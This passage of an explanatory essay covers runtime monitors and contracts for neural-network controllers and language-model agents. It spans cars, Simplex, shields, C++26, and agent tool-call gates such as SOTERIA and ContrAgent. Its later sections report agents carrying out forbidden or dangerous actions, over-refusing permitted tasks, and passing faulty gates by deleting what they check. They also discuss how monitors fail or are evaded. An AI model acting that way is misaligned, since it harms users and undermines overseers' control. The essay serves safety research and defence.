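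The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported from the preliminary findings that the operator began to steer less than a second before the impact and braked only after it. A video showed the operator looking down just beforehand. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it while the car was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in testimony prepared for the US Senate that disabling the braking had removed a layer of safety.

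The delay in Uber's software had much the same effect as observing a failed check, although the software did not use contract assertions. The program detected the danger but drove on and left the response to a person. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared slows by about 22 kilometres per hour in one second. Immediate braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the speed of impact.

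The engineers had reason to avoid braking hard at every false alarm, because the car might be hit from behind. But instead of waiting, the car could have braked at 3 metres per second squared. That would have cut its speed by about 11 kilometres per hour in the same second, and a false alarm would have caused only a mild slowdown.

### Restarting a learned controller

Supporters of halting often assume that somebody or something will restart the program. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second when the cruise-control program halts, and the program takes two seconds to restart. The car covers 60 metres in that time without any control.

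The stopping rule shows how much this matters, because it already includes the time between commands. With the car in front travelling at 25 metres per second, a command of 0 requires a gap of 38.94 metres if the next command comes 0.1 seconds later. If the next command comes two seconds later and the car holds its speed until then, the required gap is

60 + 75 − 39.06 = 95.94 metres

A car whose controller may restart at any moment would have to keep that far back all the time.

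Suppose instead that the gap is 39.5 metres and the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared just as the program halts. When the program returns, the gap is 13.5 metres. The car is still doing 30 metres per second and the one in front is doing 9. Even if the program immediately brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the cars collide about 0.6 seconds later at a relative speed of 22 metres per second. If the controller had kept running and braked at its next call, the car would have stopped with about half a metre to spare.

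One clear benefit of a restart is that it replaces corrupted memory. If a stray write has damaged the network's weights, the program loads a clean copy from storage. But if the weights were intact and the network made a bad prediction, the restarted program runs the same network, which will normally return the same command for the same input and fail the same check.

Restarting did not help Pine, because the message that caused the failure was still in its mail file, but Apache could move on to the next request. A car is somewhere between the two, because the road changes as it drives but a lorry with an unusual load can stay in front for many kilometres. A program that halted whenever the camera network misjudged that lorry might spend most of the journey restarting. Switching to a second computer running the same network would not help either, because it would make the same mistake, as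 Ariane 5's spare unit did.

Halting is much more attractive when the machine is already safe. If the program finds a damaged weights file while the car is parked, it should prevent the car from driving.

### Broken software and bad predictions

Engineers therefore need to distinguish between checks that detect broken software and checks that detect a bad prediction. The cruise controller could have both kinds:

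| Failed check | Likely cause | Would a restart help? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights no longer match their checksum | Corrupted memory | Yes |
| The gap is negative after validation | Bug in the calling code | Only if corrupted memory caused it |
| The command leaves too little room to stop | Bad prediction | No |
| The picture is unlike the training data | Unfamiliar input, which the network may handle well | No |

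A checksum is a number calculated from the stored weights, which almost certainly changes if any of them does.

The stricter view of violations fits the first two checks. After either fails, there is good reason to distrust the program's memory or code, including any code that might respond to the failure. The program should log what it can and halt, and a separate processor should have control of the brakes. Stroustrup also thinks that a separate system, if there is one, is the best place to handle a violation.

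The more permissive view fits the other two. A network with a known error rate is expected to make some bad predictions, and a bad prediction gives no reason to suspect the code around the network. That code can still read the sensors, test commands and operate the brakes. Halting the program would stop this working code because of an expected error in the network.

The categories can overlap, since corrupted weights may also produce a command that leaves too little room to stop. If the log contains the input and the command, engineers can run the same input through a clean copy of the network. Getting the same command would point to a bad prediction, while getting a different one would suggest corrupted memory or faulty hardware. The program could also recalculate the checksum as soon as a command fails its check, although this may take too long for a large network.

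In GCC 16, one setting covers every C++26 contract check in a file, which makes it easy to treat both kinds of failure alike. If that setting is `enforce`, a dangerous command ends the program just as a corrupted weight would. Engineers should therefore use enforced contract assertions only to detect broken software and check the stopping rule with an ordinary `if`. The `if` can log the rejected command for later study, but it must also send the brakes a replacement.

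## What takes over when the machine can neither halt nor trust the controller?

A simpler fallback controller, which engineers have verified in advance, takes over while it can still keep the machine safe. This design is called runtime assurance. A monitor checks each command from the untrusted controller, usually a neural network, and a switch sends the machine either that command or one from the fallback. In the cruise controller, the fallback may do nothing except brake.

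### The Simplex architecture

Most such designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which came from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented it in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* as a way to change a machine's control software safely while the machine was running. Lui Sha, one of its developers, made a broader case for it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

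*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting to explain how a verified backup can take over from an unverified program. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, delete or change any items, and then check that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes longer than specified, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct whatever the fast program does.

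This is a form of Randell's recovery block, which depends on a test for whether an answer is right, and nobody has such a test for most networks. For machines, Sha instead tests whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after a command is carried out. If it could, the command gets "the benefit of doubt", even if it may be a bad one. For a car, engineers only have to work out when braking will still prevent a crash, without defining good driving.

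Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747. The older laws were simple and well understood after more than 25 years of use. Sha thinks the normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions the secondary one can handle.

Simplex is still the usual starting point. Zheng and colleagues make it the runtime layer of their proposed agenda and would use test results to set the monitor's thresholds.

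### The recoverable set

The monitor has to act before the safety condition is broken. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away. The car hasn't broken the safety condition yet because it hasn't hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash.

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it, every state in the set meets all the safety limits, and if the fallback takes over in any of these states, the machine stays in the set from then on.

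The set therefore depends on what the fallback can do. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback turns off the pump but can't remove insulin already given. The monitor must reject an excessive dose while the patient's blood sugar is still normal, so it simulates what would happen after the dose with the pump off.

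A controller acts in steps, so the monitor must also look one step ahead, as the stopping rule already does. Phan and colleagues list three ways to do this. The monitor can shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the machine could move in one step, simulate the next step, or calculate every state the machine could reach by the end of that step.

Engineers can calculate the set in advance or have the program simulate the fallback from the current state. Hobbs and colleagues note that calculating the set in advance becomes impractical for complicated machines, while a simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two methods for systems with several candidate controllers.

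Monitors in real systems sometimes check less than a guarantee requires. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built one for a real pendulum that a motor balances upright. It checks the current state, although they acknowledge that a guarantee would require checking the predicted next state. They had little computing time to spare, and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. Their evidence is weaker than a proof, but the pendulum never left the recoverable set in their experiments.

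### A proof for the cruise controller

For the cruise controller, the proof is short. It uses the spare distance from the barrier function example:

B = gap − v²/(2b) + w²/(2c)

As before, v is the car's speed, w is the speed of the car in front, b is 6 and c is 8. The car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 39.5 metres behind one travelling at 25, so B is 3.56 metres. The network commands an acceleration of +2.

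If the program follows the command for one 0.1-second step while the car in front brakes as hard as it can, B falls to −0.45 metres. Even if the following car brakes fully after that, it will hit the stationary car in front at about 2.3 metres per second. If the program instead rejects the command and brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks to 38.99 metres but B stays at 3.56 metres, which is how far apart the cars will be when both have stopped.

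The general argument is an induction over time steps:

1. At the start, the cars are apart and B is at least 0.
2. If the network's command passes the stopping rule, B will be at least 0 at the end of the step, because that is what the rule tests. It assumes that the car in front brakes at c. If that car brakes less, B will be larger.
3. If the command fails, the fallback brakes at b or harder. The car's own braking distance then shrinks by at least as much as the car travels. The braking distance of the car in front shrinks by no more than that car travels. B therefore can't fall.
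4. In both cases B is at least 0 when the next step begins, so the same argument applies to that step and to every later one.

B also stays at or above 0 during each step, because an accepted command uses up the margin steadily and B is lowest at the end of the step.

The gap itself also never becomes negative. That could happen only if the gap reached zero while the car was still faster than the one in front. At that moment B would be w²/(2c) − v²/(2b), which is negative because v is larger than w and b is no larger than c. But B is never negative, so the cars never collide. If engineers want the cars to stop at least 2 metres apart, they can subtract 2 metres from the gap before applying the rule.

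Like the ModelPlex proof, this proof covers any network, but it depends on a safe start and on the physical assumptions behind the stopping rule. If another car cuts in 30 metres ahead, B drops to −5.94 metres. Full braking is still the best response, but it no longer guarantees safety.

### Switching, correcting and shielding

Full braking is an excessive response to a command that is only slightly too high. The program could instead change the command just enough to make it safe, which here means reducing it from +2 to +1.1. Or it could use a shield, which lets the network choose only from actions that the monitor has proved safe.

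Suppose the car in front keeps going at 25 metres per second, full braking gives 6 on a wet road, and the network asks for +2 at every step. The shielded network can choose only −6, 0 or +2, and takes the highest value allowed. These are the resulting accelerations in metres per second squared:

| Time (seconds) | Switching | Correcting | Shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −6 | +1.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +2 | −1.0 | 0 |
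| 0.2 | +2 | −1.0 | −6 |
| 0.3 | −6 | −1.0 | +2 |
| 0.4 | +2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +2 | −1.0 | 0 |

With switching, the car brakes hard for a tenth of a second in every three. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out parts and make passengers uncomfortable. With correction, the car slows gently until it matches the speed of the car in front, but it keeps almost no margin beyond what the rule requires, so an error in the assumed braking power would matter immediately. Correction is also harder to build, because the program has to find the nearest safe command, not just check whether a given command is safe. This is easy with one number to adjust, but a machine with many motors must solve an optimisation problem at every step.

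Phan and colleagues tested switching to a fallback controller in a simulated rover that drives to a target through 12 obstacles. The fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a clear heading and drives on slowly enough to remain safe. The monitor rejected a command in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points. In those runs, the fallback controlled the rover for an average of 156 steps, or about 16 seconds.

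Nesti and colleagues tested a simple form of correction on a real rover in a corridor about 2 metres wide. Their monitor uses a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and caps the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second near a wall and at 1 metre per second when it is closer still. The network normally commands at most 1 metre per second. When the researchers doubled the network's output in a simulated attack, the rover began to weave, and the monitor capped its speed in the bends and briefly on the straight. The rover finished the 20-metre course without an emergency stop. In another test, they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

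Shielding is common while a network is learning by trial and error, because it prevents accidents. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of 47 studies, explains how a shield can change the probabilities of the network's actions directly. If the network gives −6, 0 and +2 probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and the shield rules out +2, the other two rise proportionally, to 40% and 60%. This requires checking every available action. In an earlier design, the network ranks its actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one, as in the table. That design guarantees safety, but the work of building it grows exponentially with the number of states.

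A network trained behind a shield may never learn to act safely without it, so a good record behind the shield is no reason to remove it. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum for a million steps, replacing every unsafe action with a safe one and teaching the network from the replacement. They then tested each network without the shield from 1,000 starting positions, ending a run at the first unsafe action. Every run ended with an unsafe action, after about 15 steps on average. When they instead penalised the network for its unsafe actions, it completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without one. The comparison favours their own method, and other ways of training with a shield may do better.

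### Handing control back

In the original Simplex architecture, according to Phan and colleagues, a rejected controller stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. That is reasonable for a faulty software upgrade, but a car that switched permanently to emergency braking after one bad command could not complete its trip.

The simplest remedy is to require a larger safety margin before the fallback returns control than the margin at which it takes over. At full speed, Phan and colleagues' rover switches to the fallback when the nearest obstacle is about 0.41 metres away and switches back only when it is at least 0.81 metres away. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum uses an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The fallback takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1.

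A margin reduces chatter but doesn't eliminate it when the network keeps issuing the wrong command. If the cruise controller waits for 10 metres of spare distance before returning control, the car in the table brakes for 0.3 seconds, accelerates for 0.6 and then brakes again. Phan and colleagues' other method simulates the network over the next several steps and returns control only if the monitor would accept every command. This test would wait longer before returning control to a network that always commands +2.

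They also retrained the rover's network while the fallback was driving. Before retraining, the network made an unsafe choice in 100 of 1,000 test runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 updates, those figures were 8 and 970. The safety argument still holds after retraining because it doesn't depend on the network.

Sometimes a person should decide what happens next. An operator has to acknowledge an emergency stop before Nesti and colleagues' rover will follow its network's commands again. An obstacle close enough to trigger a stop may mean that the network has misread the whole scene, and the monitor cannot rule that out.

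### Why contract assertions can't do this job

If the stopping rule is a postcondition and the violation handler calls the fallback, the fallback may never run, because a C++26 build may ignore contract assertions. The language allows this because a correct program is supposed to work without them. But even a correct program can need this kind of monitor. The rover's monitor intervened in 456 ordinary runs, none of which involved a programming mistake.

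The new `enforced` label prevents a build from ignoring the check, but a failed check still can't return −8 in place of the rejected +2.

The closest C++26 comes to a switch is a violation handler that throws an exception:

```cpp
double a;
try { a = command(r); }
catch (const ContractFailure&) { a = -8; }
```

If the handler throws a `ContractFailure` when the postcondition fails, the rejected command never reaches the brakes and the caller commands full braking instead. This works only under the enforce and observe semantics, and only if `command` isn't `noexcept` and the compiler allows a custom handler.

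The whole program also shares one handler, so a failed checksum on the network's weights would call the same function as a command that leaves too little room to stop. Unless the handler distinguishes between these failures, the program would keep driving even after the checksum had detected corrupted memory.

The switch therefore belongs in ordinary code:

```cpp
double safe_command(const Reading r)
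    post (a : a >= -8 && a <= 3)
    post (a : a == -8 || room_to_stop(r, a))
{
    const double wanted =
        network(r.gap / 200, r.own_speed, r.lead_speed);
    if (wanted >= -8 && wanted <= 3 && room_to_stop(r, wanted))
        return wanted;
    return -8;
}
```

The function returns the network's command only if it is within range and leaves room to stop. Otherwise it returns full braking, which achieves a deceleration of at least 6 metres per second squared even on a wet road.

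The earlier postcondition on `command` could fail when the program had no bug. The second postcondition of `safe_command` also accepts full braking, so the function can always meet it. If it fails, there is a bug in the switch, such as a programmer returning `wanted` from the wrong branch, and detecting bugs is the proper role of a contract assertion. The check is now redundant, as Berne and colleagues require, so engineers who trust the switch can turn the check off without making the car less safe.

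`safe_command` still waits for the network, so it will never return if the network doesn't answer. Sha's sorting system uses a timer for this reason. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum monitor runs every 2 milliseconds, separately from the network, and checks whether a fresh command has arrived. The check is necessary because a round trip through the network took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. In a car, the network could likewise write each command to shared memory, and the switch could reject any that are too old.

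### Keeping the fallback independent

A fallback helps little if the same fault disables both it and the main controller, just as one fault disabled both of Ariane 5's inertial units. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of a learned component can share its design faults, and that different algorithms or sensors are less likely to fail together.

Nesti and colleagues split their rover's software between two virtual machines (isolated software computers) on a single circuit board. One runs the neural network, reads the camera and has internet access. The other runs the monitor, reads the lidar, controls the motors and has no internet connection. The neural network can only send requests to the second machine. This separation protects the motors from bad predictions and from an attacker who breaks into the first machine. But the researchers needed several attempts to divide the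 devices and processor cores between the two, and they admit that the design adds considerable complexity.

The cruise controller's measurements need the same separation. Suppose the network and the monitor both use the camera's estimate of the gap, and the camera reports 45 metres when the true gap is 39.5. The rule requires at least 39.95 metres for a command of +2, so the monitor accepts the command. A monitor with its own radar would reject it.

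*Synergistic Simplex* moves the architecture into perception, where learned and verified components can cooperate. He and colleagues also put their switch in perception. In their design for the taxiing aircraft, the monitor R2U2 can replace the network's position estimate with one from a simpler component, such as dead reckoning, which works out the current position from an earlier one and the aircraft's movement since then. Another option is to stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

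### When the fallback is the danger

Some fallbacks have an excellent record. In a case that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the untrusted controller was a student F-16 pilot, who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. A runtime assurance system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

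The designers of this system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore asked test pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they decided that the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late.

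To "do no harm", the designers had to list the situations in which the manoeuvre itself would be dangerous. The system doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a supporting sensor has failed. If the navigation unit were faulty, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. These exclusions are preconditions of the fallback, and they have to be written down and checked like any others.

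A crash involving a driverless taxi shows what can happen when such a condition doesn't hold. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, for which the planned response was to pull over, so the taxi drove on, dragging her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

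Pulling over is usually safer than standing in traffic, but not when someone is under the car. The taxi had already stopped, so staying put would have been the better fallback here. The software chose to pull over based on an incorrect assessment of the crash.

Stopping can also fail as a fallback. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before crossing. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for help at once that replies were slow, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. The company suspended the service that evening.

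One car waiting for advice is cautious and does little harm, but the trouble came from many cars needing advice at the same moment. For example, 20 workers who each answer two requests a minute can handle 40 cars a minute. If 200 cars ask at once, the last one waits five minutes in the middle of a junction. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this delay.

### What standards require

ASTM F3269, an industry standard, describes runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with the view that engineers should put most of the verification effort into the fallback, the monitor and the switch. An aircraft can then use a controller that nobody could certify by the usual methods. The standard allows several fallbacks, for example to avoid other aircraft, the ground and no-fly zones. Researchers are still working out how the switch should select among them when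 more than one of these dangers arises at the same time.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a different approach, in which the guarantee depends on simulation and the fallback doesn't need to be verified separately. The program repeatedly simulates a safe path from the current state and saves the most recent one. If it can't find a new path, it follows the saved one.

Commercial aviation requires engineers to address any dangerous failure of the whole system that is more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. If a learned controller makes a potentially fatal mistake once in 1,000 hours, the monitor and fallback can fail to catch no more than one such mistake in a million. Hobbs and colleagues give the reliability of Auto GCAS as 98%. If that means it fails in one emergency out of 50, it is a valuable safety net for trained pilots but far too unreliable to make up for such a controller.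 They also warn that runtime assurance isn't a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to first ask the driver to take over when the system reaches its limits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must slow down and stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A separate provision covers harder braking when a collision is imminent. The recoverable set depends on how hard the fallback can brake. If the fallback were limited to 4 metres per second squared, the car in the cruise control example, travelling at 30 metres per second behind a car at 25, would need a gap of 76.4 metres to hold its speed, instead of 38.94.

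## Do contracts work better for language-model agents?

Contracts work better for language-model agents than for perception networks, as long as the agent acts through narrow, well-defined tools. In such an agent, a language model carries out a task step by step, choosing which tool to call at each step. A tool is an ordinary function, such as one that looks up or cancels an airline booking. Nobody can specify the model, but the tools' developers know what each tool does, so they can write conditions on the calls. These conditions can prevent forbidden actions, but they rarely show that the agent did what its user wanted.

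A tool call is also easier to check than a braking command. The monitor can read the tool's name and arguments exactly, whereas the cruise controller has to estimate the gap. The program can hold a call for as long as the check takes, because a booking doesn't change while it waits, but a car keeps moving while the monitor checks a braking command.

### A precondition on the history of calls

Suppose an airline allows its agent to cancel a booking only after looking it up. This is a precondition on `cancel`, but it depends on earlier calls, so the program has to keep a record of them:

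```cpp
struct Call {
    std::string tool;
    std::string booking;
};

void cancel(const std::string& booking,
            const std::vector<Call>& history)
    pre (std::ranges::any_of(history, [&](const Call& c) {
        return c.tool == "look_up" && c.booking == booking;
    }));
```

If the agent has looked up only booking RES123, it may cancel RES123 but not RES456. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write the same rule as a logical formula, which in simplified form is

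∀ c₁ : cancel(x). ∃ c₂ : look_up(y). c₂ ≺ c₁ ∧ x = y

Here ≺ means "happened before". For every call that cancels a booking, there must be an earlier call that looked up the same booking.

This rule doesn't check the result of the lookup. The agent could look up a booking, find that the passenger has already flown, and cancel it anyway. Another rule therefore requires that an earlier check on the same booking returned "true" for "no flights flown". A rule can also restrict where a value comes from. For example, a refund amount must come from a booking lookup, so the agent can't make one up.

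An agent can break some rules with calls that would each be acceptable alone. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the examples of making a third transfer when the limit is two, and editing a file after its money-laundering check. A monitor that examines one call at a time would miss both. Their system, ContrAgent, uses rules written in temporal logic, as the monitors for cars and aircraft do. It handles rules without deadlines better than those monitors can. For example, if the agent must send a confirmation after every refund, the monitor can report a missing confirmation when the session ends.

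The `pre` in the example shows the condition clearly, but a real system should check it in ordinary code, as with the stopping rule. That code should sit between the model and the tools.

### Block, explain and retry

Blocking a call is usually safe because it leaves the booking unchanged. The monitor can then send the model an error message explaining what went wrong. In an example from He, Desai and colleagues, the agent looks up booking RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor blocks the call and returns a message that the agent must first check whether the passenger has flown. The agent runs the check, which returns "true", and then cancels the booking.

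This resembles a retry in Eiffel. A language model receives the explanation as new input, so its next choice can be different, whereas the cruise controller's network would normally repeat its command. But in Xiao and colleagues' healthcare tests, some agents received the explanation and were free to retry but didn't, and the share of permitted tasks they completed fell from 90% to 83%.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If the recipient is not, the agent has to ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a predefined action, or have the model re-examine its plan.

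*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) returns one of three decisions for an unsafe call: block, review or warn. Its "shadow" mode never blocks anything, which is useful for trying out new rules. In a test with 45 invented cases, *ToolContractGate* flagged all 35 unsafe calls, blocking 29 of them, and blocked none of the 10 safe ones. The decisions offer protection only if the surrounding program enforces them.

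| Response to a violation | Where it is available | Closest C++26 semantic |
|---|---|---|
| Record it and let the call run | ToolContractGate | Observe |
| Continue, but correct the behaviour within a set number of steps | Agent Behavioral Contracts | Observe, with a deadline |
| Block the call, explain, and allow a retry | Soteria, ContrAgent | None (a handler that throws comes closest) |
| Carry out a different action | AgentSpec, ContrAgent | None |
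| Ask a person | AgentSpec, ContrAgent, ToolContractGate | None |
| Stop the run | AgentSpec, Soteria, Agent Contracts | Enforce |

The most useful responses here have no equivalent in C++26. An agent's monitor can refuse one action and keep everything else running.

Soteria stops the whole run only when a tool breaks its postcondition, for example if `cancel` returns a booking that is still active. A blocked call is like a bad prediction in the car, but a broken postcondition means the tool or its contract is wrong, and Soteria's other checks rely on that contract.

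### How well blocking works

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and hotels, with 40 in each. The rules permitted some of the tasks and forbade others. They compared ContrAgent with putting the rules in the model's prompt, and with having a second language model judge each call. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
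|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the second model made the agent safer, but their main drawback was that they led it to refuse legitimate requests, especially as the number of rules grew. With ten or more rules in the prompt, the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98% because its check doesn't depend on the model, just as the stopping rule doesn't depend on the network. But the weaker model completed only 68% of permitted tasks under ContrAgent, because a monitor can't make a model more capable.

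Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. AgentSpec also prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and all violations in eight driving scenarios. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test, so the results show that AgentSpec can express such rules but don't establish whether engineers would think of them all in advance.

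### Checking a plan before the first call

A monitor that only blocks calls can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. Soteria therefore has the model write a plan first, as a small program with branches but no loops. For a cancellation, the plan might look up the booking, calculate how long ago the customer made it, and cancel it if that was within 24 hours. The program verifier Dafny checks every path through the plan. Dafny would reject this plan because no path checks whether the passenger has flown, and Soteria would send the failed rule back to the model so that it could repair the plan.

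A verifier can examine every path through a plan of this kind because the number of paths is limited, whereas nobody can examine everything a language model might do. The model may still depart from its plan, however. On 50 airline tasks with the model GPT-5.4-mini, He, Desai and colleagues counted 12 violations when the agent had verified plans but no monitor, and none when it had both. After a blocked call, the model can consult the plan to see what to do next.

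The researchers tested the full system with four models on 207 tasks covering airline bookings, shop orders, and work with files and documents. Soteria had no violations, while no other method avoided them on more than 93% of tasks. Soteria's result is expected, because the researchers used the same 98 formulas to block calls and to score the results.

The effect on task completion is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation when monitored by Soteria, compared with 56% with AgentSpec and 52% with no monitor. On the shop tasks, counting runs that broke the rules, it completed 53.5% with no monitor, 44.7% with AgentSpec, 35.1% with Agent Behavioral Contracts, and 90.4% with Soteria. Many of the unmonitored failures came from excessive caution. In one run, the agent made 11 calls to gather everything it needed for an exchange, then passed the customer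 to a human.

The benefit was smaller in some other tests. Opus completed 30.2% of the file and document tasks with no monitor and 18.6% with Soteria, although only 11.6% of the unmonitored runs succeeded without breaking a rule. In five repeats of the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, with Soteria allowed three attempts at each plan instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the main airline test, running this model with Soteria cost about four times as much per task as running it unmonitored.

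### Limits on spending

Some contracts limit the resources an agent may use. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a case from late 2025, in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper's contracts set budgets for time, tool calls and tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. A monitor totals the agent's use after each action and stops the run when a budget is used up. If an agent delegates work to others, their combined budgets cannot exceed its own.

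The experiment used 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another testing it. Agents under contract had at most 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while the others had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contracts reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, but the share of problems solved also fell, from 60.0% to 52.9%. That fall is not statistically significant, though with only 70 problems, a real loss of this size could easily go undetected. The average run under contract used only 7% of its token budget, so most of the reduction in tokens probably came from the limit on rounds and from prompts that told the agents their remaining budget.

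A call's total token use is known only when the call ends. In another experiment, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. This kind of budget check therefore prevents the next call but not the one that exceeds the limit. Engineers can reduce the problem by capping the length of each answer. If 6,000 tokens remain and the prompt takes up 4,000, the program can cap the answer at 2,000.

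### Rules that an agent may briefly break

Some rules, such as one that requires a professional tone, are too vague or too minor to justify blocking a call. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) divides rules into hard and soft ones. An agent may break a soft rule slightly if it complies again within a set number of steps, and the contract as a whole needs to hold only with a stated probability.

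Bhardwaj also models drift, the gradual departure of an agent from its instructions during a long session. If drift grows at a rate α and recovery removes it at a rate γ, it settles on average at α/γ. For example, if each turn adds 0.1 and recovery removes half of the current drift, drift settles at 0.2, where the two effects cancel out. This result applies to real agents only if they drift as the model describes.

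Bhardwaj reports that in 1,980 sessions with seven models, agents with contracts complied with 88–100% of the hard rules. Recovery from soft violations succeeded 17–100% of the time, depending on the model. The contracts also reportedly detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This comparison reveals little, because an agent without checks cannot detect violations.

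*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) objects to automatic recovery that relaxes a limit after a violation, because an attacker could then cause violations on purpose to widen the limits. It proposes stopping, logging the failure and escalating it instead. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) extends the framework to several agents working together, without assuming that their failures are independent. If three agents in a chain each keep their contracts 95% of the time, the chain might do so only 85% of the time, because their failures might never coincide.

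### Can a contract bind an agent of unknown behaviour?

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, argue that Meyer's contracts don't fit agents. Meyer's components are code whose behaviour somebody could in principle know, but nobody can assume anything about what an agent will do. They conclude that a contract has to be a postcondition on the finished work, judged by a party the agent can't reach, rather than a precondition on the agent.

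They call this party an independent gate. It has to meet three requirements:

- It is separate from the agent.
- It examines the work itself and never the agent's account of it.
- Its code and reference data are in files that the agent can't change.

The gate can return three verdicts: pass, reject, and unable to judge. It may return "unable to judge" only if it was called incorrectly or its own files are missing. If the agent submits an empty file, the gate must reject it, because producing the file was the agent's job.

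This argument is convincing for finished work, but an agent also calls tools, and a tool can enforce preconditions by refusing to run, however the agent behaves. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that if a gatekeeper admits only calls that come with a valid proof, the contract holds at every moment, whatever the agent requests. As with the stopping rule, the guarantee depends on a correct model of the environment, and the gatekeeper may refuse some harmless calls.

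Irreversible actions need a precondition, which is checked before the agent acts. A gate that runs afterward can reject a bad report and have the agent rewrite it, but if the agent wrongly cancels a booking, the seat may be gone before the gate runs. The agent must also be unable to tamper with either kind of check. A precondition offers no protection if the agent can edit the code that checks it or the record of past calls.

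Writing a good postcondition for a whole task is hard, partly because many results may be acceptable. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract for a business agent accepts any outcome in a class, which can include declining to answer or passing the case to a person.

Gates can also be faulty. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 such gates in their own published catalogue, all of which had passed review. Each would accept work if the thing it was meant to check was missing, so an agent could pass by deleting it. One gate was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citation formats that appeared in its reference list, so it never examined an invented case from an unknown series of law reports.

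After repairs, the gates rejected all 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to find the gates' faults. When they tried new kinds, the gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged work.

### Permitted calls and missing rules

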